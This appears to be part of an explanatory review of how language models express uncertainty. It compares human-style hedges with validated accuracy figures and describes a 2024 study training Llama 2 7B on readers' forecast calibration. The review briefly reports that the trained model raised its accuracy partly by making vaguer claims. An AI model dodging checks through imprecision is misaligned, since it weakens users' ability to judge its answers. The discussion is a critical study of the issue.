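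A humble tone can make people trust a model more than they should. Listeners reasonably take a person's admission of doubt as a sign of care, and they can give a model the same credit for a stock phrase. Ulmer and colleagues warn that a cooperative, unconfrontational tone may make readers less vigilant. *REL-A.I.* suggests that contrast can also increase trust, since participants relied more on "pretty sure" when it came from an agent that otherwise expressed doubt.

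However, participants in that experiment rated the doubtful agent less competent than the confident one (2.45 versus 3.35 out of 5), and fewer said they would work with it again (39.8% versus 74%). A developer who wants users to return therefore has a reason to make a model sound confident, even if that makes its answers harder to judge.

### Human norms or validated figures

Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should express doubt more the way people do. They think users will inevitably treat a conversational system somewhat like a person, though they don't want models to seem more human. They argue that a model should use similar phrases for similar probabilities, adapt to the user's knowledge and tolerance for risk, and explain why it is uncertain.

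One review of 53 papers recommends words over numbers where precision isn't essential, because a vague phrase can convey that nobody knows the exact probability. A figure such as "65%" can suggest a measurement that never took place, and people who are less comfortable with numbers may misunderstand it. However, 61% of the methods in those papers used numbers, and only 19% worked expressions of doubt naturally into the answer.

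The opposing case is for an impersonal figure checked against past results, such as "Of 500 similar answers from this system, 310 were right". Other people can test this claim, and unlike "I'm fairly sure", it doesn't suggest that anyone has searched their memory. Some of the evidence for this approach comes from Ulmer and colleagues' own review, which reports that listeners tend to prefer numbers even though speakers prefer words, and that speakers also tend to choose numbers in intelligence analysis and medicine, where misunderstandings can be serious. *Relying on the Unreliable* adds that developers should look for expressions of uncertainty that make readers think, rather than simply imitate the language people prefer.

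The usefulness of a validated figure depends on which answers the developer counts as "similar". A system might be right in 62% of all its medical answers but only 30% of those about rare diseases, and a patient with a rare disease needs the lower figure. The developer also has to recheck the figure whenever the model changes. Even an accurate figure may be a weak warning if people heed impersonal doubt less, as Kim and colleagues' result suggests.

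Human norms for expressing doubt are hard to apply to a model because they differ between languages, and even within one bilingual person. They also developed among speakers who can search their memories and who face consequences for being wrong. When decisions are repeated, the stakes are high and the outcomes are known, the case for a validated number is stronger, because users can compare it with the threshold at which they would act. Whether the doubt is stated in words or as a number, an explanation helps if the reader can check it. For example, "The two sources give different dates" gives the reader something specific to look up, unlike "I'm not completely sure."

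### Judging text by readers' forecasts

In *Linguistic Calibration of Language Models*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) propose judging a text by how well calibrated readers' forecasts are after reading it. This test doesn't assume that either words or numbers are the better way to express doubt. It also works for long texts, which contain many claims and so have no single confidence to score.

They used the idea to train Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. For each topic, they sampled many paragraphs from the model and had a stronger model merge them into one. The merged paragraph expressed more confidence in claims that appeared in more of the samples. They trained Llama on these merged paragraphs and then used reinforcement learning to improve the forecasts that its own paragraphs led to.

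Asking people for forecasts throughout training would have been too slow, so smaller models stood in for readers. For each paragraph, these models listed the possible answers to a related trivia question and gave each a probability. Llama's reward was mainly the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer.

Suppose a paragraph on treating an infection leads readers to give antibiotic A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%, and these match how often each turns out to be the best choice. With natural logarithms, the average reward is

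0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.90.

A paragraph that firmly recommends A might lead readers to give it 98%, and B and C 1% each. Its average reward is

0.6 × ln 0.98 + 0.4 × ln 0.01 ≈ −1.85.

A paragraph that firmly says A will work best scores slightly better than a hedged one on questions like "Will A work best?" when A is right, but much worse when A is wrong. Training therefore favours wording that leads readers to more accurate probabilities.

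Band and colleagues compared this new model with a version of Llama that they had trained only to give correct facts. On more than 1,000 trivia examples, people's forecasts were significantly better calibrated after reading the new model's paragraphs, and at least as accurate. Results were similar with simulated readers on more than 10,000 examples, and on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which were not part of the training. Forecasts based on the new model's text were about as well calibrated as those based on GPT-4's, although GPT-4 got many more facts right.

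The improvement carried over to short biographies of 500 people, a task the model had not been trained on. For these, the researchers scored each claim and its stated confidence directly. The new model's claims were also more often correct, but partly because they were less precise. A biography can avoid errors by saying that someone "made significant contributions" instead of naming the contributions.

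The tests with human readers leave out some difficulties of everyday use. Participants were told to ignore what they already knew about the answer, whereas a real reader weighs the model's claim against other knowledge. Many of the model's statements also gave percentages, so participants could often make a forecast just by copying a number. The results are therefore little evidence of whether readers infer the right probability from a phrase like "fairly sure".

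Better forecasts lead to better decisions only if readers act on them sensibly. The paper's mathematical guarantee assumes a reader who always picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Under that assumption, its test could help settle the dispute over wording. Researchers could give one group "I'm not sure" and another a validated percentage, or give bilingual readers the same answer in English and Japanese. They could then compare how well each group's forecasts match the outcomes.
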